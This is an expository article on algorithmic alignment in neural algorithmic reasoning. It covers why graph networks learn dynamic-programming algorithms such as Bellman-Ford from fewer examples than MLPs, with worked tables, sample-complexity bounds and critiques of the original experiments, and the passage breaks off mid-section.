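# Algorithmic Alignment: Why Networks Learn Algorithms That Match Their Structure, and What This Predicts About Learned Search

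## Shortest paths, value iteration and the networks trained to compute them

Algorithmic alignment is the thesis that a neural network learns an algorithm from fewer examples when the parts of the network correspond to the steps of the algorithm. The term is unrelated to aligning AI systems with human values. *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced and formally defined the idea. Its main example was a network that passes messages between the nodes of a graph and learns to find shortest paths.

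The thesis belongs to neural algorithmic reasoning, a field in which researchers train networks to carry out classical algorithms. *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (Numeroso, 2024) explains the motivation. A classical algorithm gives a correct answer on every input that meets its preconditions, but someone first has to reduce a messy real problem to the exact form the algorithm accepts, which can lose information. A neural network can work on raw data, but it usually comes without guarantees and tends to fail on inputs unlike its training data. A network that had really learned an algorithm might combine the flexibility of a neural network with the reliability of a classical algorithm.

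### Dynamic programming and the Bellman-Ford algorithm

Dynamic programming solves a problem by combining the stored answers to smaller subproblems. Xu and colleagues write its general form as

$$\text{Answer}[k][i] = \text{DP-Update}\big(\{\text{Answer}[k-1][j],\ j = 1,\dots,n\}\big),$$

where $i$ is one of $n$ states and $k$ counts the iterations. Each new answer depends only on the answers from the iteration before. The update itself differs from problem to problem, and is often very short.

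Finding shortest paths is a standard case. Richard Bellman's *On a routing problem* (RAND, 1956) considers N cities, with a road between every two and a travel time for each road. The times need not be proportional to the distances, because roads differ in quality and traffic. Bellman solved the problem with dynamic programming, using an iterative procedure that finishes within a number of rounds known in advance. According to *On the History of the Shortest Path Problem* (2012), Shimbel in 1955 and Moore in 1959 described the same method, and Ford in 1956 described the more general scheme behind it. The method is now usually called the Bellman-Ford algorithm.

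Ford's scheme keeps a provisional distance $d(v)$ for every node $v$: zero for the source, infinity for all the others. Whenever an edge from $u$ to $v$ offers a shorter route, the algorithm lowers $d(v)$ to $d(u)$ plus the weight of the edge. Dijkstra's algorithm, the best-known alternative, always works next on the edge whose starting node has the smallest provisional distance, so it has to rank the nodes as it goes. Bellman-Ford needs no ranking. It goes through all the edges, then through all of them again, until nothing changes. When every node updates at the same moment from the distances of the previous round, one round is

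$$d_k(v) = \min\Big(d_{k-1}(v),\ \min_{u \to v}\big[d_{k-1}(u) + w(u,v)\big]\Big),$$

where $w(u,v)$ is the edge weight. This is the relaxation step: add a weight to each neighbour's distance, then take the minimum.

The example graph has four nodes (s, a, b and c), with s as the source, and five directed edges: s to a (weight 4), s to b (weight 1), b to a (weight 2), a to c (weight 1) and b to c (weight 5).

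| Round | s | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In round 1 only the edges out of s have any effect, since every other edge starts from a node at infinite distance. In round 2 the path through b lowers a's distance to 1 + 2 = 3. Node c gets its first finite distance in the same round, which is 5, the smaller of 4 + 1 through a and 1 + 5 through b. That 5 was computed from a's old distance, so round 3 replaces it with 3 + 1 = 4.

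The shortest route to c runs through b and a and has three edges, and it took three rounds to find. In general, after $k$ rounds, every node has the length of the shortest path that uses at most $k$ edges. If the graph has no cycle of negative total weight, some shortest path visits each node at most once, so $n-1$ rounds are enough for $n$ nodes. A program that overwrites distances as it goes can finish sooner, depending on the order in which it takes the edges. In either version, the relaxation step is the same for a graph of any size, and only the number of repetitions grows.

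### Value iteration

Value iteration applies dynamic programming to decisions. In a state $s$ an agent chooses an action $a$; with probability $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ it then moves to state $s'$ and receives a reward $r$. The value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there if it always chooses well, with each step of delay shrinking a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$. The chapter *Dynamic Programming* in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning gives the update as

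$$v_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\big[r + \gamma\, v_k(s')\big].$$

A sweep applies this formula once to every state. In a small example, three states, A, B and C, lie in a row, with the goal just after C. In each state the agent can step forward or stay, and both actions always succeed. Entering the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other action earns 0, and the discount is 0.9. All values start at zero.

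| Sweep | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

After the first sweep only C has a value, because only C is next to the reward. The second sweep gives B the value 0.9 × 1, and the third gives A the value 0.9 × 0.9. Information about the reward moves back one state per sweep, much as information about a short route moves one edge per round in Bellman-Ford. A fourth sweep changes nothing, and the algorithm stops. In problems with chance or loops, the values may approach their limit without reaching it, so in practice the algorithm stops once the largest change in a sweep falls below a small threshold. The agent then picks, in each state, the action that gives the maximum.

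*Dynamic Programming* has an example that involves chance. A gambler with between 1 and 99 dollars bets on coin flips until the money reaches 100 dollars or runs out. Reaching 100 dollars gives a reward of 1 and there is no discount, so the value of a state is the probability of winning from it. If heads comes up with probability 0.4, the update for a gambler with $s$ dollars computes, for each possible stake, 0.4 times the value of the state after a won bet plus 0.6 times the value after a lost one, and takes the largest result.

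If each action has only one possible outcome, each reward is the negative of an edge weight, and the discount factor is 1, value iteration computes the negative of the shortest distance from each state to the goal. Because the distances are negated, value iteration takes a maximum where the shortest-path algorithm takes a minimum.

### Four kinds of network

The simplest network in this literature is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned vector and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every coordinate, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent to reduce the error on a set of examples. For shortest paths, the examples are graphs with their correct distances. Some experiments also supply the intermediate rows of the table above as targets, called hints.

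An MLP has no built-in structure for representing objects or the relations between them. Its input for the four-node graph could be the 4 × 4 table of edge weights, written as a list of 16 numbers. Relabeling the nodes changes the list but not the graph, and nothing in the MLP makes its answers for the two lists agree. A five-node graph needs 25 numbers, but the trained network accepts only 16.

Deep Sets removes the dependence on order. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, process every element $x$ of a set $X$ with the same function $\phi$, add up the results, and pass the sum to a second function $\rho$:

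$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\sum_{x \in X} \phi(x)\Big).$$

In practice, both functions are MLPs. Zaheer and colleagues proved that, for elements from a countable universe, a function ignores the order of the elements exactly when it has this form. Real-valued elements are harder, and the 2017 proof covered them only for sets of one fixed size. Later work, summarized in Jegelka's *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022), extended the result to continuous functions on sets of up to $M$ elements, provided the vector inside the sum has at least $M$ coordinates.

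The form is flexible enough to approximate a maximum, as Robinson (2023) shows in *CS224W*, a Stanford lecture. If $\phi$ learns the exponential and $\rho$ the logarithm, the output is $\log \sum_x e^x$, which is close to the largest $x$ when that element is well above the rest. Both are smooth functions that an MLP learns easily. But $\phi$ processes each element separately, so $\rho$ has to use the sum to recover anything that depends on a pair of elements, such as the distance between them.

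A graph network works with pairs from the start. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, wanted to predict properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and showed that at least eight existing models fit one scheme. Every node $v$ has a vector $h_v$, and in each round the network computes

$$m_v^{t+1} = \sum_{w \in N(v)} M_t\big(h_v^t, h_w^t, e_{vw}\big), \qquad h_v^{t+1} = U_t\big(h_v^t, m_v^{t+1}\big).$$

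The message function $M_t$ takes as input a node, one of its neighbours and the features $e_{vw}$ of the edge between them. The sum combines the messages from the neighbourhood $N(v)$, and the update function $U_t$ produces the node's new vector. $M_t$ and $U_t$ are learned, usually as small MLPs. The operation that combines the messages is called the aggregator, and other graph networks use a mean, maximum or minimum instead of a sum. For tasks that require one answer for the whole graph, a final readout function combines all the node vectors.

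Since every edge uses the same $M_t$ and every node the same $U_t$, a trained graph network can run on a graph of any size. In their experiments, Gilmer and colleagues also used the same functions in every round, which lets a network run for more rounds than in training. Information moves one edge per round, so after $t$ rounds a node's vector depends only on nodes at most $t$ edges away. When a task has objects but no graph, Xu and colleagues run the network on a complete graph, which connects every object to every other.

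Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are close to that last case. A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, each with a vector $h_i$. In the attention step, token $i$ receives a weighted average of transformed vectors from all tokens $j$:

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\, W_V h_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(W_Q h_i \cdot W_K h_j)}{\sum_{j'} \exp(W_Q h_i \cdot W_K h_{j'})}.$$

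$W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices. An MLP then processes each token separately. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, identifies the weighted vector with the message, the sum with the aggregator and the MLP with the update, which makes a transformer layer one round of message passing between all pairs of tokens. *X-LogSMask* (2026) states the same correspondence as a theorem about the standard encoder layer. The denominator of $w_{ij}$ runs over all tokens, so a message depends on more than its two endpoints. Summing the numerator and denominator separately, then dividing in the update step, fixes this minor mismatch.

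Despite this correspondence, the two architectures differ in practice. In a graph network, the edges determine which nodes send messages to which. A transformer has to learn from its input which tokens are relevant to one another, and if the input describes a graph, it receives the edges as ordinary data. Transformers have the advantage of speed. Joshi points out that attention runs as dense matrix multiplication, which suits current hardware far better than sparse message passing does.

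### What a network can represent and what it learns

Researchers usually test a trained network on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. If training used random graphs with ten nodes, so does the test. A good score shows that the network has done more than memorize its examples, but not that it has learned Bellman-Ford. A graph network that performs the relaxation step perfectly but runs for only two rounds is right on every graph whose shortest paths have at most two edges. On the four-node example, it would give c a distance of 5.

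Tests on a different distribution are more revealing. Jegelka mentions changes in graph size, the number of edges at each node and the range of node features. Size generalization, which is correct behaviour on inputs larger than any in training, matters here because a correct algorithm has it automatically.

In an early, simple test of this idea, Zaheer and colleagues trained networks to add up sets of at most 10 digits and tested them on sets of up to 100. Deep Sets kept its accuracy far better than two recurrent networks with similar numbers of layers and parameters, which read the digits one after another. In a second version, each digit was a handwritten image and the test sets had up to 50 images. Even Deep Sets became less accurate as these sets grew. The best classifiers misread about 1% of such images, so the chance of misreading at least one of 50 is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 40%.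 The observed accuracy closely matched this calculation. A network can have the right structure and still fail on large inputs, because small errors in a repeated step add up.

Even the less successful networks can express the right function when inputs have bounded size. Xu and colleagues proved that a graph network on the complete graph can approximate any continuous, order-independent function of a set arbitrarily closely, as long as the set has at most $N$ elements drawn from a closed, bounded region. They also proved that for every graph network there is an MLP that can represent the same functions. On a sparse graph whose nodes have no unique identifiers, however, message passing cannot even determine the diameter, as Jegelka reports. With identifiers, enough rounds and unlimited width, it can compute anything computable on a connected graph. Results for sets of at most $N$ elements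 do not establish how a trained network will behave on larger ones.

The proof for the MLP also suggests why networks that can represent the same functions may not learn them equally well. To imitate one round of message passing, the MLP needs a separate copy of the message function for every pair of objects, so ten objects require 100 copies. Further layers add up the results, and all these layers repeat for every round. To handle sets of different sizes, the construction uses a separate MLP for each size and a switch that selects among them. In a graph network, all pairs share one message function, so every pair in every example helps to fit it. The MLP's copies share no weights, so training has to fit each one separately.

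According to Xu and colleagues, a graph network only has to learn the relaxation step, while an MLP has to learn the entire loop around it. They tuned every network until it fitted its training set perfectly, but the networks still performed very differently on new examples. If all these networks can represent the same functions, why do some learn an algorithm and others not?

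## Algorithmic alignment as a claim about how many examples a network needs

Xu and colleagues proposed that a network needs few training examples when each of its learnable parts has only one simple step of the algorithm to learn. They turned this idea into a definition, proved a theorem about it under simplifying assumptions, and tested its predictions on four kinds of task.

### The definition

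The definition builds on PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Given an error tolerance $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, a training method learns a function $g$ from $M$ examples if, on a new input from the same distribution as the training data, the trained network's output is within $\epsilon$ of the correct one with probability at least $1-\delta$. The smallest $M$ for which this holds is the sample complexity, $C(g,\epsilon,\delta)$.

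Now take a network with $n$ modules, such as the message and readout MLPs of a graph network. Functions $f_1,\dots,f_n$ generate $g$ if the network computes $g$ once each $f_i$ stands in the place of the $i$-th module. The network algorithmically aligns with $g$ at level $M$ if such functions exist and

$$n \cdot \max_i\, C(f_i,\epsilon,\delta) \le M.$$

A smaller $M$ means better alignment. As an invented example, a graph network that runs for three rounds, with a separate message MLP for each round and one readout MLP, has four modules. If the hardest of the four steps takes 500 examples to learn, $M$ is 4 × 500 = 2,000. A plain MLP is a single module, so it must learn all of $g$ in one step. If learning the whole loop takes 50,000 examples, $M$ is 50,000.

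Any network can likewise be treated as one big module, in which case $M$ is the sample complexity of $g$. So the definition alone does not explain why some functions are easier to learn than others. It becomes informative when combined with a way to measure how many examples a single step takes to learn, and a proof that a network built from easily learned steps is itself easy to train.

### The cost of one step

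For the cost of a step, Xu and colleagues adapt a result by Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*. It covers functions that are sums of powers,

$$g(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(\beta_j \cdot x)^{p_j},$$

where each $\beta_j$ is a vector of coefficients and each power $p_j$ is either 1 or an even number. In the form that Xu and colleagues use, an MLP can learn such a function from a number of examples of order

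$$\frac{\sum_j p_j\,|\alpha_j|\,\lVert\beta_j\rVert^{p_j} + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Halving the permitted error quadruples the bound on the number of examples. When a module has several outputs, the bound is set by the output that needs the most examples, and each output must meet a stricter error tolerance.

The addition in the relaxation step is a single term with power 1 and coefficients (1, 1), so it contributes only $\sqrt{2}$ to the sum above. A loop over many objects needs many terms or large coefficients, which make the sum larger. Taking the minimum is not a polynomial of this form. Xu and colleagues rely on smooth approximations for it, since their graph networks add up the messages. The choice of aggregator matters much more once graphs grow beyond the training size.

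The result applies to an idealized two-layer MLP in which gradient descent trains only the first layer. The network's width has to grow polynomially with the number of examples, and each weight stays very close to its random starting value. Input vectors have length 1, and target outputs have magnitude at most 1. The graph networks in the experiments had modules with three or four hidden layers of 128 or 256 units, so the bound gives a rough idea of which steps take few examples to learn but doesn't predict how many examples those networks needed.

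### From the steps to the whole network

The central theorem is that, under three assumptions, a network that aligns with $g$ at level $M$ can learn $g$ from $M$ examples, with error of order $\epsilon$ and failure probability of order $\delta$.

- Sequential learning: training takes the modules one at a time, in order. Each module receives the outputs of the modules trained before it, and its labels are the correct results of its own step.
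- Stability: if the training inputs of a module change slightly, the function it learns also changes only slightly, by at most a constant $L_0$ times the largest change.
- Lipschitzness: a small change in the input of a learned module changes its output by at most a constant $L_1$ times as much.

For the graph with nodes s, a, b and c, sequential learning would mean training the first module to output the distances after round 1. The second module would then get the first module's slightly inaccurate distances as input and the exact round-2 distances as labels.

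The proof follows the error from one module to the next. A module starts from inputs that are already a little wrong, it learned from training inputs that were a little wrong too, and it has an error of its own. If $e_k$ is the error after $k$ modules, then, leaving aside the summing of messages,

$$e_k \le (L_0 + L_1)\,e_{k-1} + \epsilon.$$

When both constants equal 1, the bound is $\epsilon$ after one module, $3\epsilon$ after two, $7\epsilon$ after three and $127\epsilon$ after seven. Jegelka points out that this growth is not visible in the theorem because the constants, the number of modules and the size of the input are treated as fixed. The guarantee is weak for an algorithm with many rounds.

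*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) keeps small errors from accumulating. It passes the output of an ensemble of MLPs through a step function, which rounds every value to exactly 0 or 1. For a training set of a given size, the number of MLPs required grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes times the number of iterations.

### Squared differences between pairs

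To show what alignment can save, Xu and colleagues work out one function by hand. A set has $\ell$ objects, each a single number here, and the target is the sum of squared differences over all pairs:

$$g(S) = \sum_{i,j} (X_i - X_j)^2.$$

A one-round graph network only has to learn the message function $(x-y)^2$. This function is a single term with power 2 and coefficients (1, −1), and it contributes $2 \times 2 = 4$ to the bound on the number of examples needed. An MLP that reads the whole list has to learn one such term for every pair. Xu and colleagues conclude that, for a list of length $\ell$, the bound for the MLP is larger by a factor of order $\ell^2$.

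The table uses $\delta = 0.05$, sets all hidden constants to 1, and omits the division by $\epsilon^2$, which is the same for both networks. The entries show growth and are not forecasts of actual training-set sizes.

| Objects | Ordered pairs | MLP | Graph network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 83 | 7 | 12 |
| 10 | 90 | 363 | 7 | 52 |
| 20 | 380 | 1,523 | 7 | 218 |
| 40 | 1,560 | 6,243 | 7 | 892 |

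These ratios depend on how one counts errors. If every learned message can be off by $\epsilon$, a sum over $\ell^2$ messages can be off by $\ell^2\epsilon$. Xu and colleagues argue that the MLP accumulates error in the same way, and they omit the accumulation from both bounds. But the polynomial bound applies directly to the MLP's single output, which is not a sum of separately learned parts. If only the graph network's bound includes the accumulation, each message must be accurate to within $\epsilon/\ell^2$, and in the worst case that bound grows by a factor of $\ell^4$.

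Arora and colleagues bound the square root of the quantity that determines the number of examples, so strictly the polynomial sum should be squared, although some of their worked examples leave it unsquared. This second correction makes the MLP's bound grow as $\ell^4$ too. With both corrections, the two bounds grow at about the same rate, and the formula no longer gives the graph network an advantage.

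The graph network's advantage may well remain in practice, because errors in different messages can partly cancel and the bound doesn't account for the many pairs in each set that all train the same message function. Still, the corollary is better read as an illustration of the mechanism than as a measure of its size. Most of the evidence for the thesis comes from experiments.

### Three tasks that match the predictions

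Because every network fitted its training data perfectly, differences in test accuracy reflect how well the networks generalize. In the simplest task, each input is a set of 25 treasures. Each treasure has a location with eight coordinates, a value between 0 and 100, and one of six colours, and the network has to output the difference between the highest and lowest values. After training on 50,000 sets, Deep Sets was right on 96% of new sets and the MLP on 9%.

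The MLP did not lack capacity, as the tuning included versions with 16 hidden layers and versions with layers 5,000 units wide. Sorting the treasures by value before giving them to the MLP raised its accuracy to 100%. In a sorted list, the answer is the last value minus the first, a single linear term. Sorting does the looping in advance, so alignment depends on how the input is presented as well as on the network.

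The furthest-pair task uses the same treasures and asks for the colours of the two that lie farthest apart. Always guessing one particular pair of different colours would be right about 6% of the time. With 60,000 training examples, Deep Sets reached 21% accuracy and graph networks more than 90%. The theory predicts this gap because Deep Sets processes each object separately before summing, and the distance between two points cannot be written as $f(x) + f(y)$. The distance from a point to itself is zero, so setting $y = x$ forces $f$ to be zero everywhere, which would make the distance between any two points zero. This argument does not show that the task is impossible for Deep Sets, which has a second MLP after the sum.

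The third task is a shortest-path problem framed as a game. A trainer starts at level 0 somewhere on a grid with ten monsters, whose levels run from 1 to 10, and has to defeat a particular one. The trainer can challenge any monster of a higher level, and then takes over its position and level. Each challenge costs the distance travelled times the difference in levels, so challenging another monster first can lower the total cost. If the target has level 2 and is four squares away, a direct challenge costs 4 × 2 = 8. With a level-1 monster halfway, the trip costs 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. The networks receive the positions and levels but not the cost formula, so they have to learn that too. Xu and colleagues kept only games whose best route has between three and seven steps.

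Graph networks with four rounds of message passing reached 94% accuracy and those with seven reached 95%, while networks with fewer than four did not generalize well. Accuracy also rose faster with more data when the network's structure matched the algorithm better. Increasing the training set from 40,000 to 80,000 games raised the four-round network's accuracy by 23% and Deep Sets' accuracy by 0.2%. Of the experiments, this comparison is the closest to the theory because it varies the number of examples.

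Graph networks succeeded with four rounds on routes of seven steps, although Bellman-Ford would need seven rounds. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues describe a variant that needs about half as many. It computes distances forward from the start and backward from the target at the same time, then finds the best meeting point. A four-round graph network aligns with this variant, but test accuracy cannot show whether the trained networks actually used it.

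### Subset sum and the limits of dynamic programming

The last task, subset sum, was meant to show where graph networks fail. The network must decide whether any subset of a given set of numbers adds up to zero. The problem is NP-hard, meaning roughly that no known algorithm solves every large instance quickly. Xu and colleagues reason that dynamic programming cannot solve NP-hard problems, so graph networks should fail. They also built a network to match a different algorithm, exhaustive search. This network lists every non-empty subset, processes each one with a recurrent network followed by an MLP, and takes the maximum of the results. Its learned modules only have to check whether a short list adds up to zero. It reached 98% accuracy, and all the other networks did much worse.

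The result is real, but the explanation is wrong as stated, because dynamic programming solves subset sum when the numbers are integers of limited size. The program keeps a table of the totals reachable with the first $k$ numbers. A total $t$ is in the table if $t = x_k$, or if $t$ or $t - x_k$ was reachable with the first $k-1$ numbers. Computer scientists call this pseudo-polynomial because the work grows with both the size of the numbers and how many there are. Other NP-hard problems have dynamic programs too. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2026) lists one for the travelling salesman problem that takes about $k^2 2^k$ operations for $k$ cities.

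The design of the experiment makes NP-hardness even less relevant. NP-hardness concerns how running time grows with the size of the input, and each input here had only six numbers, all between −200 and 200. Possible totals run from −1,200 to 1,200, so the dynamic program needs a table of about 14,400 entries (6 × 2,401). Exhaustive search needs to check only 63 subsets, which is easy for any computer.

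A structural mismatch is a more plausible reason for the failure. A graph network keeps one vector for each number, while the dynamic program needs an entry for each possible total and processes the numbers one at a time. If so, the experiment still supports algorithmic alignment, but it does not show that graph networks fail on NP-hard problems because the problems are hard. Other architectures may match such programs better. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) cites work by Hertrich and Skutella on how large a recurrent network must be to solve the knapsack problem, which is closely related to subset sum. The designers of the exhaustive-search network built the enumeration of subsets into it, and with 30 numbers it would have to process more than a billion subsets.

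### Training without labels for each step

The central theorem assumes correct labels for every intermediate step, which are rarely available outside textbook algorithms. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this. Their experiments used ordinary end-to-end training, where only the final answer is a target, so they tested a setting the theorem does not cover.

*Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) measures how much the extra labels help. The experiment increased the number of training examples until a graph network's validation error at the last step of the algorithm fell below 1%. Training on intermediate steps cut the required number by roughly half for Dijkstra's algorithm and for Prim's algorithm, which finds the cheapest set of edges connecting all nodes. Graph networks evidently do not depend on these labels, though, since they also reached the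 threshold without them. Prim's algorithm needed more examples than Dijkstra's or breadth-first search, the third algorithm tested. The paper suggests this may be because its steps are non-local.

*Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann, 2026) provides a cleaner test of end-to-end learning. Zhou and colleagues generated target functions from small computation graphs, usually by combining eight inputs two at a time, and gave the learners only inputs and outputs. All the networks were MLPs with the same number of layers and units. One was dense, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer. For a reference network, they set to zero every weight that had no counterpart in the target's graph. The third, Learned Wiring, gives each unit a position in a three-dimensional space and connects only units that are close together. Training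 adjusts the positions along with the weights, so the network can learn its own wiring.

Zhou and colleagues trained networks on 512 to 32,768 examples and summarized each learning curve by the area under it, where a smaller area means fewer examples suffice. On a target shaped like a four-level tree, Learned Wiring reduced the area by 20% compared with the dense network, closing 51% of the gap between the dense network and the reference network. The reference network's area must therefore have been roughly 40% smaller than the dense network's. A fixed random pattern of connections did worse than the learned one on the targets made of small steps, so sparse connections alone did not produce the gain.

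This supports the core of the thesis under ordinary training. A network whose wiring matches the target's steps needs fewer examples, even when nobody labels the steps. But it covers only part of what distinguishes a graph network from an MLP, because none of these networks reuses one message function for all pairs or repeats a step in a loop, and their inputs have a fixed size.

### What a poor match implies

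Xu and colleagues compare upper bounds. An upper bound guarantees that a certain number of examples is enough, so a larger bound for the MLP does not prove that the MLP needs more examples, because it might be possible to prove a much smaller bound. Jegelka calls the result a gap in upper bounds. Showing that a poorly matched network must fail would require a lower bound on the number of examples it needs, and algorithmic alignment does not provide one.

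Zhou and colleagues' measurements fill part of this gap. Dense networks needed more examples than Learned Wiring on every type of target built from small steps, and the difference was largest, 56%, on targets made of separate modules. But the dense network did better when the target was a single function of many inputs. Such a function has no smaller steps for the wiring to match, so restricting the connections only makes it harder to learn. After Zhou and colleagues added 24 irrelevant inputs, the dense network did worse on this target too, probably because the learned connections made it easier to ignore those inputs.

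Zhou and colleagues also review older statistical theory on the subject. For smooth functions in general, the number of examples required grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If a function is made up of steps that each take few inputs, the number required by certain estimators grows exponentially only with the number of inputs to each step. These guarantees assume that training finds the best or nearly the best solution, so they do not establish what gradient descent achieves with a dense network.

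### Who chooses the steps

One good decomposition is enough to show that a network aligns with a task, but showing that it does not align would require ruling out every possible decomposition, including those from algorithms nobody has thought of. Finding the best decomposition is generally hard, and Xu and colleagues compare the problem to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output.

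The prediction therefore depends partly on the analyst. In the monster game, an analyst working from ordinary Bellman-Ford would have predicted that four rounds were too few, while one working from the two-way variant would have predicted that four were enough. For subset sum, the analyst considered exhaustive search and overlooked the dynamic program. The framework can accommodate both results, but it would be more convincing if the analyst had chosen the decomposition before seeing the accuracy.

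Zhou and colleagues partly avoid this problem by fixing the target's computation graph in advance and letting the network find its own wiring. They note that several graphs can represent the same function, so even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the one that generated it. Still, on a score that combines missed and spurious edges, the learned wiring matched the target's graph more than three times as well as untrained or randomized wiring did. The networks missed edges more often than they added spurious ones.

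*Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) instead defines alignment for a network that has already been trained. It considers algorithms that repeatedly apply a local rule on a graph, and states the condition in terms of the network's internal representation. Researchers can look for this kind of alignment in a particular network, but the definition is less useful for choosing an architecture before training.

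### Inputs outside the training distribution

PAC learning assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and the central theorem also assumes a limit on input size. The experiments stay within these conditions, using 25 treasures, ten monsters or six numbers in both training and testing. A network could meet the definition of algorithmic alignment, reach 95% accuracy in the monster game and still be useless with 20 monsters. Guarantees outside these conditions needed a different kind of proof, about the parameters that training arrives at. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) gave the first such proof for a specific algorithm.

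### A statement for all architectures

Xu and colleagues' definition of algorithmic alignment requires a separate analysis for each pair of network and algorithm. Kratsios and colleagues prove a far more general result about what networks can represent. They write an algorithm as a circuit, which is a fixed diagram of elementary operations such as addition, multiplication and maximum. They then replace each operation with a small network and keep the wiring. If the circuit computes a function to within $\epsilon$, the resulting network computes it to within $2\epsilon$, and the circuit's size determines a bound on the network's size. The theorem covers a broad class of feedforward networks, including many MLPs and transformers.

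Kratsios and colleagues use shortest paths as one of their examples. For a graph with a fixed number $k$ of vertices, the function from edge weights to shortest distances is continuous and changes no faster than its inputs. From these properties alone, the standard bound on the size of a network with error $\epsilon$ is of order $\epsilon^{-ck^2}$ for some constant $c$. Kratsios and colleagues use the circuit of a dynamic program to get a network whose number of non-zero parameters grows only as $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Reducing the error from one hundredth to one ten-thousandth doubles this logarithm but multiplies the standard bound by $100^{ck^2}$.

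The dependence on graph size is less favourable. Kratsios and colleagues' general bound for circuits with maximum and minimum operations grows exponentially with the number of successive operations, and shortest-path circuits get deeper as vertices are added. They describe such factors as the worst case for the general construction.

Like alignment, this theorem connects the steps of an algorithm to the parts of a network, but it counts parameters rather than examples. Kratsios and colleagues explicitly leave training time out of their bounds. They conclude that nearly all feedforward architectures have the power to approximate functions, so architectures should be compared on other properties, such as symmetry and behaviour in training. The general theorem does not automatically cover graph networks, because they require some weights to be equal.

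A generic network is large enough to implement a compact version of a shortest-path algorithm, so a lack of size is unlikely to explain its poor results in Xu and colleagues' monster game. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs and no loops, so a graph with one more vertex requires a new circuit and therefore a new network.

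## Why message passing resembles dynamic programming, and where the match breaks

Xu and colleagues argued that graph networks align with dynamic programming in general, but they worked through only one algorithm, Bellman-Ford. In *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, Dudzik and Veličković (2022) tried to make the general claim precise. They use category theory, but the central idea requires only arithmetic. A single template describes both a round of dynamic programming and a round of message passing. This template also helps identify the dynamic programs that an ordinary graph network does not fit.

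### Expand, score and recombine

Dudzik and Veličković, following earlier work by Oege de Moor, split every dynamic program into three parts. *Expand* lists the subproblems that a problem depends on. *Score* computes what each subproblem's answer contributes, and *recombine* merges the contributions into one answer. In Bellman-Ford, expanding a node gives its neighbours, scoring adds an edge weight to a neighbour's distance, and recombining takes the minimum. Value iteration has the same parts, with reachable states in place of neighbours.

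Expanding turns any dynamic program into a graph. Each subproblem becomes a node, and an edge runs from one subproblem to another when the second needs the first one's answer. On this graph, scoring corresponds to the message function and recombining to the aggregator. In Bellman-Ford, the graph of subproblems is the input graph, but for most other dynamic programs it is a different graph that someone has to construct. Dudzik and Veličković assume that the graph of subproblems is known in advance.

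### One template, two kinds of arithmetic

A neural network multiplies and adds real numbers, whereas a shortest-path algorithm adds numbers and takes minima. To cover both, Dudzik and Veličković use two unspecified operations, where $\otimes$ combines the values that make up one message and $\oplus$ merges the messages that arrive at a node. Together they must form a semiring: $\oplus$ gives the same result in any order and grouping, $\otimes$ gives the same result in any grouping, each has a neutral element, and $\otimes$ distributes over $\oplus$.

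Ordinary multiplication and addition form a semiring. So do addition (as $\otimes$) and the minimum (as $\oplus$), a system known as min-plus arithmetic. Its neutral elements are 0 for addition and infinity for the minimum. The distributive law becomes

$$w + \min(x, y) = \min(w + x,\; w + y),$$

which means that extending the shorter of two routes by a road gives the same length as extending both and then choosing the shorter.

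The template, which Dudzik and Veličković call an integral transform, has three steps:

1. Pull back: every edge copies the data it needs, such as the value at its starting node.
2. Combine arguments: on each edge, $\otimes$ turns the copied data into one message.
3. Push forward: each message goes to the node at the end of its edge, where $\oplus$ merges it with the others.

In its simplest form, the result at node $v$ is

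$$h'(v) = \bigoplus_{u \to v} \big(h(u) \otimes w(u,v)\big).$$

In the second Bellman-Ford round on the four-node graph, nodes s, a and b start with distances 0, 4 and 1. Node a receives messages from s and b, plus one from itself through a self-loop, so that it can keep its old distance. The self-loop's weight is the neutral element of $\otimes$, which is 0 in min-plus arithmetic and 1 in ordinary arithmetic.

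| Edge | Value pulled back | Weight | Min-plus message | Ordinary message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s to a | 0 | 4 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 × 4 = 0 |
| b to a | 1 | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| a to a | 4 | 0 or 1 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Merged at a | | | minimum: 3 | sum: 6 |

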